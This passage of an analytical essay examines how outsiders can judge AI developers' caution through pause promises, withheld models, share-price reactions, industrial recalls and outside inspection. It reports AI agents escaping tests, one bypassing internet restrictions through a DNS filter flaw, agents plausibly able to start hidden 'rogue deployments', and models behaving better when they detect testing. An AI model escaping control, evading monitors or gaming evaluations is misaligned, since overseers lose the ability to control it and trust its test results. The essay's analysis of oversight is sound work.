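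The legal duty also may not apply to the document that people have read about. Anthropic meets its statutory obligations mainly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A customer who wants to know which promises a court or regulator could enforce should start with the compliance framework.

### Agreements among rivals

If a developer refuses to promise a pause because its competitors would overtake it, the obvious remedy is for all of them to make the promise together. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $2 billion if it stopped alone, but only $200 million if everyone stopped. A careful developer could then afford the promise, which would cost it an average of $10 million a year.

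A careless developer still could not join, because the joint promise would cost it $100 million a year. If the agreement takes effect only when everyone joins, its refusal prevents the pause, though outsiders learn who refused. Or it might sign because it expects another company to refuse, and get credit for a promise that will never apply. Anthropic's own competitor clauses have this weakness, because a company can safely promise to match its rivals' safeguards if it doubts that all of them will adopt safeguards worth matching.

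In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. According to Quartz, it warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to cheat is enormous.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, proposed shared "evolving limits" on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and called for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that moves only after a company has satisfied somebody else would still restrain it. But Downes is right if each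 company can decide for itself that its safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity as a yardstick, which may be better than relying on a company's own judgement of danger. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is taken before the later stages of training. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten on average, its perplexity is 10, and a lower figure means better predictions. A promise not to go below a given perplexity until certain safety milestones have been reached would leave much less room for argument than a promise to stop when a model becomes "highly capable".

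Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures over time, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He also explained that loss would make an imperfect limit because it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write programs and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and put its money into that stage instead, so its models might become much more dangerous while their loss hardly changed. The promise would then fail the fifth test, because its cost would no longer vary with the harm.

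Under the proposal, each company adopts the limits individually, possibly for a legal reason. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on the 18th, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Companies that merely behave alike haven't necessarily made an agreement, but a published promise to slow down if others do comes closer to one.

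Antitrust law may prohibit a joint promise to pause even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Until courts or regulators settle the matter, careful and careless developers alike can cite antitrust risk as a respectable reason to stay out of a joint promise.

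A law that imposed the limits on everyone would avoid both the antitrust problem and the fear of being overtaken by domestic rivals. Amodei now proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Under such a law, agreeing to the limits would no longer be a choice, so outsiders would have to judge developers by how well they complied.

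## Pausing work or holding back a model

A developer that stops training or withholds a finished model has begun to give something up for the sake of caution, whereas one that only promises to pause has not. Outsiders can infer from a pause that the developer is probably careful, but also that it probably stopped because it saw something worrying.

Suppose half of all developers are careful, and one new system in five is dangerous whoever builds it. Careful developers pause work on nine in ten dangerous systems and one in ten harmless ones. Careless developers pause work on only two in ten dangerous systems and never on harmless ones. An outsider who sees a pause should raise their estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 87%, and of the chance that the system is dangerous from 20% to 73%. A regulator deciding which company to watch can worry a little less about this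 one, but a customer thinking of using the system before the developer has repaired it should be more worried.

### What a pause costs

The length of a pause is a poor measure of its cost. In the table's invented example, a six-week delay costs $200 million before counting any gains, the same as the pause in the previous section.

| Effect of a six-week delay | Cost |
|---|---|
| Sales lost, at $25 million a week | $150 million |
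| Customers who wait and buy later | −$30 million |
| A tenth of the computers standing idle, at a total rent of $50 million a week | $30 million |
| Later contracts lost because rivals caught up | $50 million |
| **Cost before any gains** | **$200 million** |
| Public trust, easier hiring and influence over regulation | −$50 million |
| **Net cost** | **$150 million** |

A pause would cost a careless developer about as much as a careful one, so if neither gained anything from it, it would be little better as a signal than burning money. But a careful developer uses the time to repair its system. Suppose the pause costs each developer $150 million, and that repairs save the careful one $180 million in accidents and lawsuits but save the careless one, which makes few repairs, only $20 million. The careful developer then gains $30 million by pausing and the careless one loses $130 million,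 so only the careful one pauses. Quek calls a cost that can be offset in this way a reducible cost.

One company's pause may do nothing to slow the industry, however sincere it is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative version of the model, three racing labs get through the "takeoff", the period when AI rapidly becomes more capable, in 18 months. A common rule on research would stretch this to 69 months. If only one lab holds back, the race doesn't slow, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. So outsiders can't judge whether a pause is genuine by looking at what rivals do next.

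### The first Claude

Anthropic had an early version of Claude working in 2022 and chose not to release it. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET used this delay as an example of a costly signal in its 2023 brief. It described the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and thought the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

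The brief was more critical of OpenAI. It credited the company with publishing a "system card", a long account of the risks of GPT-4, but argued that the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed the card. Competitors had hurried to catch up with ChatGPT, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, also sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her that the brief could harm the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the brief as an academic paper. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. She later accused him of misleading other directors, after the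 brief appeared, to push her out.

Toner's praise for Anthropic deserved some extra weight because she helped govern its competitor, OpenAI. But Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot is only modest evidence of care. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic could not have known in 2022 how much it was giving up. Its motives should be judged by the sacrifice it expected to make, which was probably much smaller than the one it made. Anthropic was also a small company that might have struggled to serve millions of users. And OpenAI's leaders had reportedly heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which encouraged them to release their own quickly, so the delay may not have prevented the rush it was meant to avoid.

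Anthropic could also have ended the delay on any day by releasing Claude. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that carry a penalty for the sender if it backs down, but Anthropic's losses came from waiting, and a release would have stopped them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public (*The Deferral Trap*). The model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could repair their systems before others had similar models. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*).

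Altman's description could be accurate even if Anthropic's concern was sincere. A company with a weak model couldn't have made this announcement convincingly, because its partners would have found no vulnerabilities to repair. The announcement was therefore strong evidence that the model was powerful, but weaker evidence that Anthropic was careful, because the restriction brought a lot of publicity and customers couldn't see how many sales it had cost.

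A company that is short of computing capacity also gives up little by restricting a large model, because it couldn't have served everybody anyway. Outsiders could infer the reason for a restriction from when it ends. A shortage of capacity is the probable reason if it ends when new data centres open, but safety is more likely if it ends when software makers have repaired the flaws or when better safeguards are ready.

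Outsiders can't learn how careful a developer is from a halt that somebody else imposes. In June 2026 the Trump administration took another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, out of service and wanted the company to fix a jailbreak before restoring it. The model was still unavailable a week later, according to *AI #173*. The halt may have cost Anthropic as much as a voluntary pause of the same length, but a careless developer would have had to stop too.

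### Pauses after an accident

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026, after their models escaped from tests or tried to.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August, two weeks | Models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test | Some training | Alerts to staff within 30 minutes, then an automatic halt if nobody resolves them |
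| Anthropic, after late July, several weeks | Two incidents, one of them in a test by the UK AI Security Institute | Training of unreleased models | A system that blocks escape attempts, and much less access to the internet |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent got around internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Two new layers of blocking, then no internet access in frontier training |

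*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two earlier pauses. These pauses are fairly weak evidence of care. Even a careless company may pause for a while after its models break into somebody else's computers, because its customers and regulators will be angry. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have given them another reason to pause.

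OpenAI's September pause is more informative. An agent assigned to look up information exploited a weak filter on DNS, the system computers use to find internet addresses, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and it reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI considered this less serious than its earlier incidents but still stopped all training of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) also reports. Because it stopped over a smaller problem, OpenAI is probably using a stricter standard than before.

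OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run in which the agent had escaped, even though the run already penalised such behaviour. A careless developer would have repaired the filter and resumed the run, but OpenAI planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on its task. If the abandoned run had used $40 million worth of computing, OpenAI lost that money, whereas a company that only pauses for eleven days can carry on where it left off.

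ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for other businesses kept running throughout the pause, so the company lost almost no immediate sales. The incident was also bad news about OpenAI's systems, because it happened after the company had strengthened its monitoring in August. In October OpenAI went further and cut off internet access during frontier training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). That may be a better sign of care than the pause, because the restriction slows some kinds of training for as long as it lasts.

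Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the August pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Ad hoc pauses are also weaker signals, because a developer can time them for a convenient moment, such as a week when its engineers were going to replace equipment anyway.

### Anthropic's three delays

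On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced several delays at once, nine months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The delays stop different work and have different costs, though news reports tended to treat them as one.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment |
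| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No length given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

Amodei announced a six-week pause in Anthropic's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the pause, and called it "very substantial" in such a close race (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the company can continue research and the later stages of training in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three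 days, although he thought this slightly too low. If he's right, Anthropic gave up very little of its lead.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also mentions METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped all progress for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year, including the pause, as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

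Delaying a general release reduces sales more directly, but the company can still use the system itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models developers who agree to slow down. In that model, a longer gap between what a firm has built and what it has released makes cheating more attractive, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A developer that holds back a release while its researchers use the system may therefore be protecting the public from misuse without slowing down.

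The delay to internal use is the most interesting of the three because it takes a valuable tool away from the company's own researchers, which a developer that cared only about staying ahead would be reluctant to do. But outsiders can't see this delay. Amodei did not give its length in the passage quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and only employees know how much work they would otherwise have given the model.

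Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If 150 people each do work worth $2 million a year, the transfers divert $300 million worth of work a year from making models more capable. They are probably better evidence of care than the pretraining delay, because they last longer and the people involved would notice if they were not real. Anthropic could still move the staff back without announcing it.

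The 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to build its successor received less attention than the six-week delay, but it could set Anthropic back more. Lifland estimated that keeping up the wait throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Anthropic describes its own wait as an experiment, so the company could easily end it before the total setback became large.

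### Did investors reward the pause?

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They were up 12% when Europa Press published *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa ante el aplazamiento* (2026), and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, according to ABC News. 정 (2026) calculated in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that the day's rise added $190 billion to the company's market value. If the pause caused the rise, any sacrifice it involved came with a very large gain for shareholders.

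Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a price change a piece of news caused. They work out how a company's shares normally move with the market, usually from several months of daily prices, and then subtract the change this predicts from the actual change. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day. If Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the index, they would have risen 2.9% without any news, which leaves about 13% to explain.

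But nobody could know how Anthropic's shares normally moved, because they had traded for only six days before the announcement. They rose 10.98% on the last of those days, a Friday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). A 13% rise would be extraordinary for an established company of this size, but it doesn't stand out much for a share that had just risen 11% in a day.

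Other news could also explain the rise. Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and on Monday Reuters reported that the company had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in security companies jumped, including an 11.9% rise at Cloudflare. 정 also suggests that investors were buying because Anthropic's shares were cheap, since they had fallen below their original price of $83 the week before. Amodei's essay appeared before the market opened, so the first price of the day reflected both the essay and the weekend's rumours.

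Even a perfect event study would produce only one figure for the whole announcement, which combined three delays, the staff transfers, the 14-day wait and proposals for new laws. Investors might have expected the delays to cost Anthropic $20 billion and still have bid up the shares because they liked everything else. They might also have concluded that the next model was unusually powerful, or that Anthropic felt far enough ahead to wait. To estimate the cost of a pause, researchers would need several pauses by companies that had been listed for years, on days without other important news. They could also check whether competitors' shares rose. Alphabet's rose 7.4% that Monday, but Alphabet both competes with Anthropic and owns part of it.

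If investors do reward pauses, a pause becomes a worse signal. In the example above, a pause costs $200 million, and the repairs are worth $180 million to the careful developer and $20 million to the careless one. The careful developer will pause for a reward of more than $20 million, but the careless one will pause only for more than $180 million. If the reward is $50 million, outsiders can tell them apart because only the careful developer will pause. If it is $250 million, both will pause, and the careless one might spend the six weeks on publicity instead of repairs.

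### What the sceptics say

Publicity is the most obvious alternative explanation for a pause, and Amodei is fairly open about one benefit of it, which is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. This may well improve the industry, but it also means Anthropic gets good staff in return for its restraint, so outsiders should weigh that benefit against what the company gives up. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times pressures that aren't obvious force its decision.

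A company may also announce a delay when it had no work scheduled that the delay would affect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be outrageous, and that somebody would blow the whistle. That is a reasonable point about an outright lie. But if Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in December and then chose January for safety reasons, "at least six weeks" might overstate the delay without any employee feeling obliged to correct it. The company could settle the question by showing an independent body its training schedule from before the decision.

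Others suspect a political motive because of the timing. The delay ends in January, around when a new Congress convenes, and Democratic leaders have said that regulating AI will be a priority. In the same essay, Amodei argued for laws that would block training or release when safeguards lag behind. A company that has already slowed down would benefit from a law that made its competitors do the same.

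A careful company could still want such a law, however, because it would lose less under it than a careless one. In the previous section's example, a law that forced developers to pause whenever safeguards were late would cost the careful developer an average of $10 million a year and the careless one $100 million. But a careless developer could also ask for the law if it was sure Congress would never pass it.

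Another, more sympathetic commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic's position is consistent, because it asks everyone to slow down, itself included, but won't stop alone. If Amodei believes a rival would handle the technology worse, he would consider a long unilateral pause a mistake. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a short pause that the developer doesn't take the danger seriously.

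### Warnings that rivals distrust

A developer often pauses in the hope that others will take its warning seriously. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines why they might not. In this model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Each lab would gain if the other slowed down, so a lab that hears a warning suspects its rival of exaggerating the danger.

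Suppose there is a real danger 20% of the time, and a lab always warns its rival when there is. If the lab also warns half the time when there is no danger, a warning should raise the rival's estimate of the probability of danger only from 20% to 33%. If it warns only 5% of the time when there is no danger, the estimate should rise to 83%. The same warning can therefore be much more convincing from one lab than from another.

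In the model, labs set their thresholds for acting too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together. A lab can also destroy trust in the evidence it shares by disclosing only its most alarming results to make a warning sound more serious. A warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify it themselves.

A pause can be a credible signal because the lab gives something up, unlike a lab that warns others to slow down while it keeps training at full speed. But a pause helps only if rivals can see that the lab has stopped. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a model in which faster detection reduces what each lab loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. In this model, when the labs trust each other moderately, more transparency can at first prevent an early stop that would otherwise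 have happened, but it helps again once detection is fast enough.

Ding shows that a warning can make a rival speed up even when the rival believes it. Dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced models, so a lab that has verifiably found one is probably ahead, and its rival may decide to catch up. Labs that are far ahead have the most to lose from this, so they are more likely to stay silent.

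Suppose 60% of the labs with a dangerous finding are far ahead, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks there's at least a 50% chance that the lab issuing a warning is far ahead. If the rival speeds up, a lab that is far ahead loses $60 million and any other lab loses $20 million. A warning is worth $70 million to the lab that issues it, mainly because others then fix the danger, and preparing one costs anything between nothing and $200 million. Under these assumptions, labs report 24% of their dangerous findings, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings.

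If a government pays labs $35 million for each warning, they will report 36% of their dangerous findings, but the rival will speed up after three quarters of those warnings. The share of dangerous findings that cause the rival to speed up rises from 12% to 27%, even though all the warnings are true.

Ding also finds that if a lab's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to warn them implies that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk. An outside reward removes that guarantee, and a jump in the lab's share price could do the same, since it would give the lab a reason to warn even when the warning made an accident more likely.

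### Tylenol and the 737 MAX

Companies in other industries have had to decide whether to withdraw a product that had killed people. In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkiller capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide. On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia.

| | Johnson & Johnson, 1982 | Boeing, 2018 and 2019 |
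|---|---|---|
| Cause of the deaths | Poisoning by an outsider, probably in shops | Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor |
| Time from the first deaths to full withdrawal | About a week | Four and a half months, and a second crash |
| Was it voluntary? | Mostly | No, regulators had begun to ground the aircraft |
| Cost | More than $100 million for the recall | About $20 billion for a grounding of 20 months |

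Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles of Tylenol across the United States, although the known deaths were all around Chicago. Federal officials had reportedly worried that a national recall would encourage imitators. The company then brought the drug back in packaging that showed whether anybody had opened it, and within about a year the brand had regained most of its lost customers.

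The recall is good evidence that Johnson & Johnson was careful, because it acted quickly, at great expense, and before anybody had shown that its factories were at fault. However, the recall cost the company less than the value of the bottles suggests, because many shops had already taken Tylenol off their shelves and frightened customers would not have bought much of what remained. The recall also did not guarantee that the new product was safe. In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking another poisoned Tylenol capsule, and the company stopped selling capsules without a prescription only after her death.

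Boeing had much stronger reasons to doubt its product. About a week after the first crash, it sent airlines a bulletin on how pilots should respond to a faulty sensor, and it began work on new software. But it kept delivering the aircraft and insisted the planes were safe. In December 2018, an internal analysis by the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without changes, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

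China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and Europe followed a day later. Boeing recommended a worldwide grounding on 13 March, the day the United States ordered its own. Passengers could learn almost nothing from this recommendation about how careful Boeing was, because by then a careless company would have made it too. The same recommendation in November 2018 would have been very informative, because Boeing would have given up deliveries that regulators still allowed.

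Boeing's shares closed at a record high on 1 March 2019, nine days before the crash in Ethiopia. Investors had seen the public accident reports and had been rewarding the company for carrying on.

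## Letting outsiders inspect the system

Passengers on the Boeing 737 MAX had to judge its safety from Boeing's behaviour because they couldn't see what the regulator saw. The Federal Aviation Administration's estimate of about 15 more fatal crashes became public only in December 2019, a year after the agency made it. Anyone who had read it in 2018 would not have had to guess what Boeing believed.

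An inspection can give outsiders evidence about a system's safety even if the developer loses nothing by allowing it, as long as outsiders can trust the tester. For example, the tester might find that the model helped plan a cyberattack during testing. A warranty or a pause, by contrast, is informative only if an unsafe developer would lose too much by copying it.

### Why silence can count against a developer

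Grossman's 1981 paper on warranties also considers sellers who can prove how good their products are, and Paul Milgrom made a similar argument that year in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose five developers have yearly chances of a serious failure of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Each knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. If none of them does, outsiders will assume each has the average chance, 5%.

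The developer at 1% gains by proving its figure. The average among the other four is then 6%, so the developer at 3% also gains by proving its figure, because outsiders would otherwise assume it was 6%. That raises the average among the silent developers to 7%, so the developer at 5% discloses too. The average is then 8%, and the developer at 7% discloses. Only the developer at 9% is left, and outsiders can work out its figure from its silence.

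This reasoning implies that outsiders should think the worst of any AI company that refuses inspection, but it depends on several conditions that AI companies often don't meet.

One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose it costs a developer $25 million by exposing secrets to rivals, and that appearing one percentage point safer is worth $10 million. The developer at 1% would gain $40 million by not being taken for the average of all five, so it discloses. The developer at 3% would then gain $30 million by not being taken for the average of the remaining four, so it discloses too. The developer at 5% would gain only $20 million, so it stays silent. That leaves three silent developers, and outsiders can't tell which of them is the most dangerous.

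Outsiders must also expect disclosure. If they assume 5% for every silent developer, the developers at 7% and 9% are better off saying nothing. A developer that has never tested for a danger has no results to publish, and if outsiders accept that excuse, careless developers have a reason not to test.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, the research group that has inspected Anthropic, thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. A developer that chooses what to show can also mislead people with true results, for example by publishing the 15 tests its model passed and leaving out the five it failed.

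To get around these problems, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposed outside audits, records of how developers build their systems, and precise measurement of the computing a project uses, so that others could check a company's claims. In his later essay, Brundage pointed to chemical factories, where inspectors look for weapons production while protecting the owners' trade secrets. He also wrote that no testing of AI models before release had come close to the assurance he had in mind.

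### Who inspects the developers

Governments ran some of the early inspections. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software, and the strength of its safeguards. Tests like these give outsiders evidence about one model, but little about how carefully the company works.

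In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. It began with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its commitments. They can therefore collect evidence about how careful the developer is, as well as about the system. In October six METR employees started working at Anthropic, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Johnson lists SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, as a third embedded evaluator.

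| Arrangement | Who chooses and who pays | What the reviewer sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR, which took no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment but used free computing | Internal data, tools and staff, though Anthropic can decline requests | Its conclusions, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic chose Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Access like an employee's | No agreed standard yet |
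| Full review of an Anthropic risk report | Anthropic chooses, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report with almost no redactions | Anything except confidential information |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR, with the companies' cooperation | The most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and some private information | A public report |

None of these reviewers can stop a release. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic leaves the final decision to its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Johnson reports that Amodei has suggested letting a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted, which would need a new law.

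The policy also requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, the judgement outsiders would most like to check. The trust can ask for a review at other times, and Anthropic has invited several reviews that the policy didn't require.

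Accenture's independence is harder to assess than METR's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be less than 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion, too little to make it financially dependent on Anthropic. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would train to use Claude. A harsh evaluation of Claude would therefore be awkward for the Accenture staff who sell it.

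Google, Meta and OpenAI have given outsiders some access too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it studied these companies' internal models and Anthropic's for its first Frontier Risk Report. Elon Musk's xAI was not included. The risk report concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. Companies that wanted only good publicity would have been unlikely to help with such a report. But a finding about the four companies together is of little use to a customer choosing between them.

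OpenAI is also introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. A review at that stage can hold a model back, which METR can't do. But unless outsiders can read and question the safety case, they learn only that OpenAI itself considers the model safe enough.

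### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside.

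He is right about authority, and METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic does look small. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. That is about half a year of one person's work to assess a company with thousands of employees. But METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice, which is some evidence that friendship hasn't made METR lenient.

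The first disagreement concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had judged unable to automate AI research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed the model had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why this was inaccurate. Five of the 16 had at first given more worrying answers, which Anthropic then discussed with them. Anthropic counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question.

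The survey was also too coarse to show that the risk was very low. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace a junior researcher within three months. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. It expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey. When the review came out in May, customers had been using the model for about three months.

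Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed publication and requested no redactions. Allowing an embarrassing review is better evidence of care than allowing a favourable one, because a careless company would have had an obvious reason to veto the embarrassing one. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's embedded team, but it can still require redactions.

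The second disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's policy uses a doubled rate of progress as a danger threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

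METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without an inspector who could see the private report, the public would have known only that the figure was below two.

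The public still can't check METR's own estimate of a rough doubling. Bot Mutiny reports that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR. With a range that wide, the evidence Anthropic redacted could matter a lot. Anthropic told METR it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. METR's right to say when important evidence is missing partly remedies this, since readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

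Some inspections leave readers less dependent on the inspector. METR also investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Cotra writes that anyone who reads METR's report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can, although METR didn't publish the prompts it used.

### Volkswagen and staged access

A company that knows an inspector is coming can prepare. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official laboratory test for nitrogen oxides. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from two of its models on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other up to 20 times. The cars' software recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still, and it switched the pollution controls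 fully on only during the test.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators had threatened not to approve its next year's diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The official test accurately measured how the cars behaved in the laboratory but was nearly useless as evidence of how they behaved elsewhere.

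Even an honest AI developer that writes no such software could show inspectors a misleading result. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, and Cotra warns that training may have just taught them to do well on the tests that companies publish.

In Volkswagen's case, the remedy was for researchers to measure the cars on the road as well as in the official laboratory. Employee-like access allows something similar, because an evaluator can read records of what agents did during months of real work at the company. Testing a finished model for a week is closer to the laboratory test.

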